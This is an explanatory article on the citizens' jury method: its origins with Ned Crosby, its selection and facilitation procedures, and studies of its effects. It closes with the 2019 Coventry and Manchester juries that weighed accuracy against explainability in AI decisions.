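# The citizens' jury and its use in deliberating about AI

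## Ned Crosby and the design of the citizens' jury

A citizens' jury is a panel of roughly 12 to 30 lay people, chosen to resemble a community, who hear evidence on a policy question for several days and then make recommendations. The commissioner, which orders the jury and receives its recommendations, may be a public authority, a research institute or a community organisation. Juries have dealt with water pollution, the siting of a hospital and a city's ten-year budget. In 2019 two British juries on artificial intelligence considered how far organisations should explain automated decisions.

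The citizens' jury takes its name from the courtroom jury. *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, a guide from newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs such panels, explains the parallel: the public accepts the verdict in a murder trial without studying the exhibits because it trusts that ordinary people had time to study them and that nobody pressured the jurors. Unlike a court's jury, which decides what happened and gives a binding verdict, a citizens' jury says what ought to happen, and the commissioner can ignore it unless it has promised otherwise.

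### Crosby's idea and the Jefferson Center

Ned Crosby (1936–2022), an heir to the Washburn Crosby flour-milling company of Minneapolis, spent twelve years in graduate school and received his doctorate in political science from the University of Minnesota in 1973. In *Ned Crosby, 1936-2022*, Gastil (2022) describes how his interests shifted during those years from measuring psychological traits to the ethical question of what would make a moral judgement about public policy a good one. According to the notes to newDemocracy's podcast interview *Citizens’ Juries with Ned Crosby and Pat Benn*, this question arose from his worry about moral relativism, the view that no moral judgement is better founded than any other.

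Gastil's example is the Vietnam War. A military analyst can estimate what a bombing campaign will cost, but the analyst's training does not settle whether the campaign is right. Crosby concluded that randomly selected citizens reasoning together would settle such questions better than technical experts or philosophers. That is a strong claim about who holds moral authority. newDemocracy's *The wisdom of small crowds* (2021), which a later head of Crosby's organisation helped to write, makes the milder assumption that technical expertise and lived experience have equal standing and that a jury is a way to combine them. A commissioner can accept this milder claim without having any view on relativism.

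Crosby worked out the process in 1971, while writing his dissertation, and founded the Jefferson Center in 1974 to refine it. According to the center, he originally wanted citizens to bring more reason and empathy to discussing policy or judging candidates. Nearly all of the design effort went into promoting reason. Crosby told the Star Tribune that the caring side "just comes out naturally" once people from different walks of life meet (*Twin Cities philanthropist sees our best hope for common ground*, 2019).

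For the Center's first nine years, Crosby tested the basics of the method, alone or with a small part-time staff. Policy juries became more frequent in the 1980s, beginning with one on farming and water quality for eleven Minnesota state agencies and nonprofit organisations. In a 1986 article in *Public Administration Review*, Crosby and two co-authors still called the juries "citizens panels". The Center eventually trademarked its set of components as the Citizens Jury, but people still use the term loosely. Frost, Mandizha and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Development of Orphan Drugs Include Wider Patient Engagement?*, observe that health researchers often cut the process to a day or two and seldom explain why. Their own jury of 19 people with a lung disease and their carers lasted one day, and they explained that a longer event would have been too hard on the patients.

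The Center ran 22 juries in the 1990s, its busiest decade, including two national ones in 1993. It also tried juries on elections. In 1990, one assessed where the candidates for governor of Minnesota stood on the issues, and another weighed the two candidates in Pennsylvania's 1992 race for the US Senate. C-SPAN (1992), the public-affairs television network, announced a three-hour programme on the Pennsylvania jury. The Internal Revenue Service deemed the exercise a form of campaigning, which a nonpartisan nonprofit was not allowed to do. Crosby and his wife, Pat Benn, later turned from juries on candidates to work on ballot measures, which led to the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review. The Center is now called the Center for New Democratic Processes.

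Peter Dienel, a sociologist in Wuppertal, Germany, devised nearly the same process three months before Crosby, according to newDemocracy, and neither man heard of the other until 1985. According to a comparison by REGROUP, a European research project, each of Dienel's panels, called planning cells, has about 25 members, and a project with several cells involves 100 to 500 people in total. A citizens' assembly is larger than a jury and usually lasts longer. It often has 40 to 150 members or more; British Columbia's, which met in 2004 to choose a voting system, had 160. A deliberative poll surveys some 250 to 500 people privately before and after they deliberate, so it produces a measure of how their opinions changed rather than a joint recommendation. The general name for all of these bodies is mini-public.

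### The charge and the people who check it

Each step of the standard procedure guards against a way the panel could go wrong or look rigged. Two three-day juries in Greater Manchester are a good example, because their organisers followed the Center's 2004 manual, used a facilitator from the Center and published their papers. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) describe how they set up the juries in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, and HeRC (2016), the Manchester health-data research centre, published the moderators' script.

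The work begins with the charge, the question or questions the jury has to answer. It must be specific enough to produce usable advice and neutral enough not to steer jurors toward the answer its author wants. In Manchester a five-member board spent nine months on the wording. In the final version, jurors had to suppose that a body within the National Health Service (NHS) wanted to create new records, stripped of names, from the files of family doctors and hospitals. The first question was whether the body should have permission, and whether patients should be able to opt out or have to opt in. The second was which of seven kinds of user, from NHS managers to insurers, should then have access. The charge mentioned the small risk that someone could still identify a patient. Jurors who disliked all the options on the first question could write their own in under 30 words. newDemocracy has found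 that agreeing on a plain and neutral question takes longer than any other part of the negotiations with a government sponsor.

Whoever writes the charge usually has a stake in the answer, so an oversight panel of outsiders checks the charge, the materials and the witness list for bias before the jury meets. Pekkonen, in *Citizens Juries*, a toolkit written with contributions from Crosby, recommends filling the panel with stakeholders from a range of interests, so that each watches the others. Tully and colleagues instead looked for people with no conflict of interest, and found three, from a national advisory group on confidentiality, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator. The three reviewed the design, the choice of witnesses, the questionnaires and some of the slides, and the organisers changed several items as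 a result. This did not fully rule out conflicts of interest, since the regulator also supplied one of the witnesses. Pekkonen also recommends having several funders, so that the jury is harder to suspect of working towards one funder's verdict.

### Filling the seats

Public meetings attract people who already care about the subject. To reach others, organisers of citizens' juries build a large pool of potential jurors and select from it. In newDemocracy's version, invitations go by post to a random sample of addresses, willing recipients register online, and a second random draw fills the seats. Organisers have to contact far more people than they need. For one jury in Alberta, described in *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion*, they posted 3,000 information packages. Tully and colleagues advertised on websites for job-seekers and research volunteers, emailed community groups and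 spoke to groups of retired people, which gave them 355 eligible applicants for two juries of 18.

The Jefferson Center recommends 15 to 24 jurors, though it has run projects with as few as 12. This range is large enough to cover the community's variety and small enough for quieter jurors to be heard. However, a purely random draw of so few people can't be relied on to reflect that variety.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and organisers draw 18 jurors entirely at random. Each juror has a 0.9 probability of coming from outside the group, so the probability that all 18 do is 0.9^18, or about 15%. The probability that exactly one juror belongs to the group is about 30%. Even with 24 jurors, there is an 8% chance that none belongs to the group.

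Stratified selection deals with this by reserving seats. If the organisers set aside two of the 18 places for the group, the probability of its absence falls from 15% to zero, provided the pool contains two members who are willing to come. These are some of the targets that Tully and colleagues set for each 18-seat jury, with the make-up of the two juries at the end, when each had lost one member:

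| Trait | Share of population | Seats reserved | Jury 1 and jury 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 51% | 8–10 | 8 and 9 |
| Aged 60 or over | 28% | 4–7 | 3 and 3 |
| Ethnic groups other than white | 15% | 2–4 | 3 and 3 |
| Degree-level education or above | 27% | 4–6 | 5 and 5 |
| Thinks the risks of data sharing outweigh the benefits | 34% | 5–7 | 5 and 6 |

A plain draw would have left the third of these groups with fewer than two seats about 22% of the time.

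The guarantee covers only the reserved traits. If people who look after a disabled relative are also a tenth of the population, and caring is unrelated to the traits on the grid, there is still a 15% chance that the jury includes no carer. If caring is linked to one of the reserved traits, the quota happens to help a little. Reserved seats also can't correct for how the pool was recruited. Most of the Manchester jurors came through an employment website, so the jury was made up mostly of job-seekers even though it was balanced to match the census. The most worrying version of this problem is that people who distrust data sharing might stay away from a jury about it. The organisers addressed this with the last row of the table, which was possible only because a national survey had already measured that attitude.

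Paying jurors also guards against skew, because without payment the jury would over-represent people who can afford to give up three days. The Alberta organisers offered 400 Canadian dollars, with accommodation for jurors from out of town, and Crosby's juries offered child care. In Manchester the organisers also paid four reserves per jury to stay until lunchtime on the first day in case a juror failed to appear. The reserves then went home, because a later replacement would have missed too much evidence to be useful.

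### Witnesses and questions

Jurors depend on what other people tell them, so a lopsided witness list could decide the outcome in advance. The Center's method uses two kinds of witness. Impartial witnesses supply background and, in Manchester, had instructions to keep to the facts. Partial witnesses are advocates who argue for a position from both facts and values. The Manchester juries heard a family doctor on what a patient record contains and an official on the law. On the second day they heard a researcher who favoured wider use, a privacy campaigner who opposed it, and an ethicist who argued both ways. An advocate does more damage when jurors mistake them for a neutral expert, so it matters that the organisers told jurors which kind of witness they were hearing.

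In newDemocracy's juries, the members do much of the work of choosing witnesses. At an early session, they say what they need to know and whom they would trust to tell them. This reduces the organisers' power, but it takes time. newDemocracy allows at least 40 hours of meetings, while the Jefferson Center gives three to six days as typical.

Under the Manchester script, each witness spoke for 30 minutes and answered questions for 15. The questioning is meant to bring out what a smooth presentation omits, and the moderators kept questions and answers short so that more jurors got a turn. After the jurors had conferred, the impartial witnesses came back to clear up confusion and point out anything important that the groups had missed. The researcher and the campaigner were not scheduled to return, so neither could have the last word.

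### Small groups, plenary sessions and the daily check

In any group of 18, a few confident people will do most of the talking unless someone stops them, and much of the script is designed to do that. Moderators opened discussions by asking for someone who had not yet started one to speak first, had jurors direct comments through them so that two jurors could not start a private argument, and asked frequent speakers to hold back. They generally read handouts aloud, on the assumption that not everyone reads equally well. Before hearing any evidence, the jurors practised on a question where their answer would have no consequences, whether to merge some emergency medical services.

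After each impartial witness, the jury split into three groups of six. Each juror first wrote down alone, one point to a card, what they would need to remember to answer the charge. The group then passed an object round the table, and only the person holding it could speak. That person laid down a card and read it out, and anyone with a similar point put theirs on top, without discussion. Once all the cards were out, the group debated them and chose its three to six most important points. The order is clever because jurors write down their own thoughts before they learn what the more assertive members think. Back in plenary, the groups took turns to offer one point at a time until none remained, and the list went up on the wall. The juries spent over half their total time deliberating, in small groups or in plenary.

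Moderators with this much control over a conversation could also steer it, so at the end of each day jurors filled in a questionnaire on whether the facilitators, or anyone else, had tried to push them towards a conclusion. Most of the Manchester jurors reported no such pressure. A few did, chiefly from the witnesses, and one mistook the uneven quality of the presentations for deliberate manipulation. The questionnaire can only detect pressure that jurors notice. Jurors have no way to report a witness who was never invited, so the process relies on the oversight panel to catch such omissions.

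### The recommendations and the reply

The Center has jurors give their recommendations in their own words, because a report that staff draft after the jurors have gone home can drift towards what the staff or the commissioner wanted to hear. In Manchester, the jurors proposed reasons for and against each option and ranked them by vote. Each juror had three votes and could not give all three to one reason. The lead facilitator then put the draft report on a screen and edited it in front of the 17 jurors until they accepted it as a fair account. newDemocracy asks for 80% support before a recommendation stands and lets the report record minority views, so that a narrow majority's view is not presented as the whole jury's.

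The last step is the commissioner's reply, which may never come. newDemocracy wants a public commitment before the jury starts. The commissioner should at least promise to respond. A promise to try the recommendations out is better, and an agreement to carry them out is best. In its guide to public participation, the US Environmental Protection Agency assumes the strongest commitment, expecting the sponsoring agency to implement the jury's decision. Pekkonen is less optimistic, noting that authorities have no obligation to act without a prior commitment, and suggests inviting the jurors back to discuss in public what happened to their advice.

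The Center has seen both outcomes. Crosby told the Star Tribune that the 1984 water-quality project helped bring an extra $10 million for conservation. The NHS followed a 2018 jury's advice on where to put a new hospital in the Forest of Dean. In each of these projects, someone had a decision to make and wanted help with it. The national projects of the early 1990s had no such decision-maker, and the Center hoped to sell the results afterwards but could not. Crosby compared those juries to a person who steps into a barroom fight to break it up and gets pushed away by both sides.

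## What studies of citizens' juries show

Most of the evidence on citizens' juries comes from surveys of jurors before and after they meet. These surveys can show that opinions changed but usually not why, because few juries have a comparison group. Reviews of many juries can show how closely organisers follow the method, but only where organisers report what they did. Experiments can establish cause and effect, but Gastil (2018) argues in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* that no realistic experiment can test everything the theory of deliberation covers. Researchers can still test one part at a time, such as whether reading a panel's findings makes voters better informed.

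### The health-records juries of 2016

The Manchester organisers ran their jury on health records twice in January 2016, a week apart, with the same witnesses, facilitators and programme but different jurors. Of the 66 health juries that Street, Duszynski and colleagues (2014) reviewed in *The use of citizens' juries in health policy decision-making*, only eight were paired in this way.

At the end, 33 of the 34 jurors voted to let the NHS body create the records. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted an opt-in, and three thought it enough for the body to publish its plans. Tully and colleagues conclude that informed citizens do not think privacy should prevent research that benefits the public. But the jurors hardly needed persuading of that. On a questionnaire they filled in before the first witness spoke, not one of them chose "no". These are their individual answers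 at the start and the end (the closing questionnaire was separate from the final vote, and its totals differ slightly):

| Should the NHS body create the records? | Jury 1, before | Jury 1, after | Jury 2, before | Jury 2, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, and publish its plans | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes, with an opt-out | 8 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Yes, with an opt-in | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
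| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The shift was in jurors' views on consent, and it occurred mostly in the first jury, where five of the six jurors who had wanted an opt-in switched to an opt-out. Nineteen of the 34 jurors changed their answer, but the totals understate this because some changed in opposite directions.

Opinion shifted further on who should have access. The number of jurors willing to let a drug company use the records to plan research on an untreatable genetic disease rose from 12 to 22. For a private firm comparing hospital death rates, it rose from 6 to 16, and for insurers setting premiums, only from 2 to 4. Jurors seem to have cared more about what the data would be used for than about whether a private company was using it, and both juries gave public benefit as the main justification for access. However, according to the juries' official report, *Health Data on Trial* (2016),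 one juror from each jury complained that the crib sheets for this question gave more weight to the case for sharing than to the case against, so the sheets may have caused some of the shift.

The second jury only partly repeated the first jury's results. Jury 1 voted 17 to 0 to allow the records, and jury 2 voted 13 to 4. Jury 1 preferred an opt-out to an opt-in by 16 to 1, and jury 2 by 12 to 5. A commissioner who had run only one jury would have reported either unanimous support for allowing the records or opposition from nearly a quarter of jurors. Chance could explain the difference in that vote. If four opponents had been distributed at random among the 34 jurors, all four would have ended up in the same jury about one time in ten.

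The form of the question also affected the jurors' answers. When the facilitator asked whether patients should have any choice at all, eight members of jury 1 said that publishing the plans was enough. Only two of the eight kept that answer when they voted on the full list of options.

### Learning and talking

The Manchester questionnaires can't separate the effect of the witnesses from that of the other jurors, but an Australian jury allowed a closer look. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes how twelve people spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the rainforest of far north Queensland. Environmental groups wanted it closed and local residents wanted it open. The jurors had a briefing and a site visit on the first day, heard witnesses on the next two, and spent the last on discussion and writing. Before and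 after the jury, each juror ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. At the start, seven ranked closure last and two ranked it first. By the end, seven ranked it first, and eleven ranked bitumen last.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which jurors weigh the arguments privately as they listen. Niemeyer and Blamey trace some of the changes to particular evidence. Campaigners had long claimed that run-off from the road was damaging the coral reefs, but the research presented to the jury contradicted this. The residents' need for access looked weaker once jurors learned that the government was upgrading an inland route. The site visit reminded one juror of the area's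 international importance, but another, who had driven the track years earlier, saw how much forest had grown back and came to think of it as resilient.

One jury of twelve is weak evidence, and the two phases overlap, since jurors conferred on their questions for up to 20 minutes after hearing witnesses. Still, in three later juries on wind farms in Scotland, whose 47 members answered questionnaires at four points, opinion again moved most while jurors were hearing witnesses, even though the organisers gave discussion just as much time. But the discussion is not redundant. In Ireland in 2011, a control group that received the same information packs as the members of a mini-public but never met to deliberate changed its opinions less. Jurors probably listen more carefully when they know they will have to defend a view in front of others.

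The Scottish juries also showed that a jury's views depend greatly on who attends. All three followed the same programme, but the Helensburgh jury, in an area where a wind farm was under consideration, started out the most hostile to wind power and became much more so. Most of the Helensburgh recruits who didn't attend had been moderate supporters.

### Reviews of many juries

Street and colleagues searched the health literature from 1995 to 2010 and assessed the juries they found against three criteria from the political theorists Smith and Wales. Inclusivity requires that a broad range of citizens take part and that every viewpoint has an equal right to be heard. Deliberation requires respectful, uncoerced discussion aimed at the common good. Active citizenship requires that taking part has some influence on the decision, for instance through a contract that obliges the commissioner to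 respond.

The juries did badly on inclusivity. Organisers of 50 of the 66 said they wanted a representative panel, but only 33 juries were documented well enough for the reviewers to check, and just nine of those were free of obvious skew. The others generally had too many women and too many people with high incomes and a good education. The organisers of the nine all stratified on a broad range of traits, approached people directly or through a market research company, and paid a substantial fee. Random selection without these measures did not ensure a representative panel. One jury drawn at random from the electoral register, stratified only by area and with no fee, had no young people.

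Results on deliberation were mixed. The organisers used a facilitator in 21 of the 28 studies, but they often left the facilitator's role and training unclear. Nearly two-thirds of the juries lasted only one or two days, although the Jefferson Center's handbook recommended four or five. Some jurors in the shorter juries complained that they had too little time. Street and colleagues still think a one-day jury can give usable advice if the charge is narrow and concrete, and they warn that insisting on the full procedure could lead authorities to hold no jury at all.

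The results for active citizenship were the worst. Only three of the 28 studies described a decision-making body committing even to consider the recommendations. This is partly because the organisers were researchers, and most researchers have no power to make a health authority listen.

All of these counts depend on what organisers chose to publish, which is often very little. *CJCheck Stage 1* (Thomas, Sims and colleagues, 2016) reports a 17-item checklist, drawn up with other jury researchers and applied to 38 published studies. None of the studies covered every item. Almost all gave the number of jurors, but a third did not describe how jurors were recruited, and only two made the experts' presentations available. That last omission is serious because witnesses seem to influence jurors' opinions so much. Thomas and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how variations in method affect a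 jury's conclusions.

South Korea's national health insurer held two one-day workshops with panels of 30, chosen from about 2,000 volunteers by traits that included disability and illness. It surveyed the participants before and after the information session and again after the debate, so its data could help to separate the effects of the information from those of the debate. But according to *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops*, the documents remain closed to the public, and a researcher with access saw only summaries, which were no use for further analysis.

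### Voters and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

Researchers can use the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, which Crosby helped to design, to test whether a panel helps people who were not on it. Oregon's voters decide many laws directly. For selected measures, a state commission has an organisation convene a stratified random panel of 20 to 24 registered voters, who question campaigners from both sides and independent experts over four or five days. The panel then writes a one-page statement with its key factual findings and the best accurate arguments for and against the measure. The state prints this statement in the official pamphlet that goes to every registered voter.

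*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled survey experiments on 13 such reviews, held in Oregon and four other states between 2010 and 2018. In the month before each election, the researchers randomly varied what voters read and then asked them true-or-false questions about the measure. Each answer scored from −2 for confidently wrong to +2 for confidently right. The researchers collected 67,120 scores from 10,872 voters on 82 factual claims.

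Reading the statement made voters better informed. About 60% of those who saw it picked the right answer, compared with 44% of those who did not. That is a gap of about 16 percentage points, but Gastil and colleagues also put the gain at about 10. The smaller figure is probably safer, because in their statistical model, reading the statement multiplies the odds of a more accurate answer by 1.45, which would raise 44% to roughly 53%. The average effect was small, at 0.18 of a standard deviation, but it appeared for 12 of the 13 measures.

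The statement also informed voters better than the official voter guide, whose neutral, technical language can be hard to read. Voters who read only the panel's statement got 50% of the answers right, compared with 44% for those who read only the guide. Adding the statement to the guide raised the score from 49% to about 60% for the measures where the researchers could test the combination. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally, which is evidence against the concern that people accept only the facts that suit their party.

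Voters with more faith in ordinary people's ability to talk through their differences gained more from reading the statement, so trust in the panel may be part of why it works. The experiments did not compare the statement with an equally short and plain page by experts, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from the panel's deliberation. They measured what voters knew and did not establish whether the statement changed anyone's vote.

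### Objections and replies

A citizens' jury is far too small to measure public opinion. If half the public holds a view and organisers draw 18 people at random, the standard error of the jury's share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 18), or about 0.118. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. About one time in ten, at least 13 of the 18 jurors would be on the same side. A pollster needs over a thousand people to get the margin down to three points.

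Defenders reply that a jury is not meant to be a poll. Tully and colleagues call their findings qualitative and do not claim that they generalise statistically. Niemeyer and Blamey argue that a jury's most defensible product is the judgements that moved its members, not their final opinions. The two Manchester juries fit this view, since they agreed more closely in their reasons than in their votes. This is a good reply, but a commissioner who accepts it should stop presenting results like "33 out of 34" as national opinion.

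People who agree to spend three days on a subject may differ from those who decline. In Manchester, 66% of applicants leaned towards data sharing, compared with 52% in a national survey, although the survey dated from 2014, when the press was running many stories about the sale of hospital records. The organisers corrected for this by reserving seats according to attitude, but they set targets only for which side people were on. *Health Data on Trial* acknowledges that a disproportionate number of the pro-sharing jurors held that view strongly. The nine unskewed juries in the review by Street and colleagues suggest that quotas and fees help.

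Whoever sets a jury's charge and picks its witnesses can strongly influence its answer, and the Queensland finding makes this worry more pressing. *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?* (Krinks, Kendall and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most consistent critics of early British health juries were members of the Community Health Councils, which were local patients' watchdogs. They feared "managed consumerism", in which a health authority chooses the question and the witnesses with little or no input from patients, then presents the result as the public's view.

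Organisers usually guard against bias by keeping commissioners out of most design decisions. The Manchester commissioners, who had a direct interest in using patient records for research, helped to write the charge but had little say in the rest of the design. This works fairly well against a one-sided list of witnesses, but less well against differences in status between witnesses. At a jury in Wales, a woman who gave evidence as a service user complained that she had received less time and fewer questions than the professionals, and that her evidence had counted for less as a result. Some facilitators have also told jurors not to discuss their own experiences of illness, because they are there as citizens and not as patients. Krinks and colleagues object that this silences people who reason mainly through personal stories. A panel can therefore include a wide range of people and still fail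 Smith and Wales's first test, which covers who is heard as well as who is selected. Organisers could fix part of this by giving every witness equal time. In at least one later jury, testimony from patients did shape prominent recommendations.

Authorities can adopt the recommendations they like and ignore the rest, though Tully and colleagues report that Melbourne's council was carrying out virtually everything its budget jury proposed. Degeling, Rychetnik and colleagues (2017), in *Influencing health policy through public deliberation*, also note that reviews have found juries influencing health policy. But a jury could count as influential even if the authority used it to support what it already planned. Successes are also more likely to be written up than failures, a problem Gastil and colleagues warn of in databases of deliberative projects.

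Authorities should arguably keep some discretion, because nobody elected the jurors and voters can't remove them if their advice turns out badly. A public promise to respond, which newDemocracy treats as the minimum, preserves that discretion but makes it harder for authorities to quietly pick and choose among the recommendations. Evidence from the health juries suggests that few commissioners have made such a promise.

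The wider public has no say in what a jury concludes and has not heard the evidence that changed the jurors' minds, so there is little reason to expect it to accept the result. The Oregon review is the best answer to this problem so far, because the panel informs voters and leaves the decision to them. Over 40% of Oregon's voters seek out the panel's statement when it appears in the pamphlet. Most juries are not linked to a ballot and have no pamphlet that reaches every household. Their reports go to whoever commissioned the jury, who may or may not publicise them.

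## The 2019 UK juries on explaining AI decisions

Early in 2019 two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each spent five days on whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned the juries with the Greater Manchester Patient Safety Translational Research Centre, which was studying what the public thought about AI in healthcare. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, an independent review of the British AI industry recommended in 2017 that the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, develop a framework for explaining AI decisions, and the government gave them the job in April 2018.

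Explainability is how far an organisation can give people the reasons for an AI decision that affects them. It is a particular problem for deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from many examples. Such a system can be very accurate, but even its developers may be unable to say how it reached an answer. A patient may well want reasons for a diagnosis, but a law requiring them could push hospitals towards a less accurate system. The ICO decided that the subject was too complex for surveys or focus groups.

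### Three systems and four scenarios

Citizens' Juries c.i.c., a British social enterprise, ran the juries with the Jefferson Center and largely followed the center's usual procedure. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Each jury had 18 members and the same programme, materials, witnesses and facilitators. An oversight panel of three checked everything for bias towards either accuracy or explanation.

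On the first two days, two witnesses covered the trade-off and the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for putting explanations first. The jurors spent the next two days on four imaginary cases:

- The NHS uses AI to diagnose strokes.
- The NHS uses AI to match donated kidneys with patients.
- A private company uses AI to shortlist job applicants.
- A police force uses AI to choose which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecuting them.

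For each case, jurors chose between three systems. System A was an expert system, which applies explicit rules. System B was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. System C used deep learning. Jurors watched a video interview with someone who knew the field. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University London, told them what kind of explanation each system could give. They then discussed the case in small groups and voted anonymously for one of the systems.

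| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Errors per 1,000 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75%, below a human expert | Full: the reasoning is traceable from start to end | 250 |
| B | 85%, level with a human expert | Partial: it is clear which factors matter, but not how | 150 |
| C | 95%, above a human expert | None | 50 |

As the last column shows, choosing A over C means accepting 200 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, or five times as many, in return for an explanation. A partial explanation means accepting 100 more than with C. The organisers chose these figures to give jurors a clear choice, not to match the performance of real systems. They used the same figures in all four cases, so any difference between the votes on kidneys and on job applications could not be due to different error rates.

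### The votes

These are the combined votes of the 36 jurors, with the number who said it was very or fairly important for the person affected to get an explanation:

| | Stroke | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose C (no explanation) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
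| Called an explanation important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

The health votes were lopsided, even though 23 of the 36 jurors had said before selection that they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved. In the kidney case, only three jurors voted against C, the system that gave no explanation, so at least 20 of those 23 must have voted for it. Similarly, at least ten of the 13 jurors who thought a kidney patient should get an explanation still chose C rather than accept 200 errors per 1,000 to get one.

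Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The jurors' views seem far from the physicians', which may be because the survey did not ask the physicians to give up any accuracy for explainability.

No system won a majority in the criminal justice scenario. System A came first with 15 votes, but 21 jurors wanted a more accurate system and 28 wanted at least some explanation. The eight who chose C would probably have taken B as their second choice, in which case B would have beaten A head-to-head by 21 to 15. A police force looking for the option that most jurors would accept should probably have picked B.

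The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment. In Manchester each system got six votes, while in Coventry 14 of the 18 jurors chose B. If the 20 votes for B had been split randomly between the two juries, a difference this large would occur less than one time in fifty. But jurors who have talked to each other all week don't vote independently, so one persuasive discussion in Coventry could explain the difference. The overall majority for B on recruitment is therefore weaker evidence of what jurors prefer than the total suggests.

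On the last day the jurors answered some general questions. None thought that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one wanted an explanation from AI where a human would not normally give one. Most jurors wanted the AI's explanation to resemble a human's in contexts where a human would normally explain the decision.

### The jurors' reasons

In the stroke case, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis, and some pointed out that stroke patients rarely ask how the doctor reached it. In the kidney case, a Coventry group compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not the order the balls came out in. Jurors also noted that an explanation is of limited use to patients who can't change the medical facts behind a decision. They still expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions.

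A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can act on an explanation, and jurors valued feedback that would help people improve. They also cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted that any vacancy has a single best candidate. They thought more accurate shortlisting would mainly help the recruitment company's reputation.

Jurors argued most passionately about criminal justice. Some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all. Others thought an explanation would give offenders something to work on, or start a conversation between them and the police. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI* adds that jurors wanted explanations as proof that the system was not biased. But worry about bias also led a few jurors to lean towards C, because they thought police officers were biased too and a machine might correct for it.

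Some of the objections to C came up in the health discussions, though jurors mostly voted for it. One juror pointed out that a system trained on past transplants would have little data on people who had been too ill to receive one, and so might widen existing inequalities. Others asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis, or feared that doctors would rely on the system and lose their skills.

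### Jurors and witnesses

Accounts of the recruitment differ. The Jefferson Center lists the method as "random selection", although the same page describes radio, newspaper and job advertisements. Participedia's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a public database of participation projects, records a "stratified random sample". According to van der Veer and colleagues, 451 people applied, and 32 of the 36 jurors came through a job website. The organisers then used stratified selection to balance the juries by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. That is a respectable method, but people had to see an advertisement and apply, whereas "random" suggests that anyone in Coventry or Manchester might have received an invitation. The jurors received £500 each, plus £25 for expenses.

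People who have been looking for work may care more than most about feedback on failed applications, which is directly relevant to the recruitment vote. The jurors could also have leaned one way on the trade-off they had to vote on. The organisers matched them to a national survey of 2,074 adults, and 64% of both groups were uncomfortable with full automation, but the survey question was about decisions without human intervention and did not mention explanations.

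The contrast between health and the other cases has a further weakness, which van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge, in that the jurors heard different kinds of testimony. In the health cases they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker at the Stroke Association, a charity. In the others they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to it. No rejected applicant or offender spoke. It is hard to tell how this affected the votes. A rejected applicant might have strengthened the case for explanations, which would have widened the gap between the domains, or might have complained mostly about the mistake.

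The study team tried to keep its own hopes from influencing the analysis by having people who had not designed or run the juries interpret what the jurors said. However, Niels Peek, who had helped set up the juries, also helped refine the final themes, though this doesn't affect the vote counts.

### The assumed trade-off

This matters for policy only where there is actually a choice between accuracy and explanation. The ICO conceded that the choice may be a false dichotomy, since some experts hold that even highly accurate systems can be explained, though with more difficulty. Van der Veer and colleagues add that complex models tend to be better at capturing complex patterns, but not every medical decision involves such patterns, and a fairly simple model is sometimes about as accurate. In those cases, the patient can get an explanation without giving up accuracy. By 2021, research supported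 the trade-off for some tasks but not as a general rule.

The accuracy figure the juries were given for system C was also generous for its time. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 25 studies in which deep learning did as well as health professionals at diagnosis from medical images, which is system B's level of accuracy. The ICO accepted that the juries had arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about robustness, which is how well a system holds up when conditions change. It defended the simplification as a way to learn what people thought of accurate but opaque systems before these became common.

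Later systems may well reach 95% accuracy, but the jurors were weighing the gap between the best system that can explain its decisions and the best that can't. If that gap were two percentage points instead of 20, choosing the system with a full explanation would mean 20 extra errors per 1,000 instead of 200. Nobody asked the jurors about a gap that small. Nearly all of them voted as though 200 extra errors was too many in healthcare, but their votes don't show what a hospital should do when the difference is small. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid part of the problem by running a simple model alongside a complex one and showing users both results.

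The ICO also admitted that the wording may have led jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision rather than the minority who get a wrong one. Industry representatives who later discussed the findings asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. This is a serious objection, because an explanation is most valuable to someone who needs to contest a mistake.

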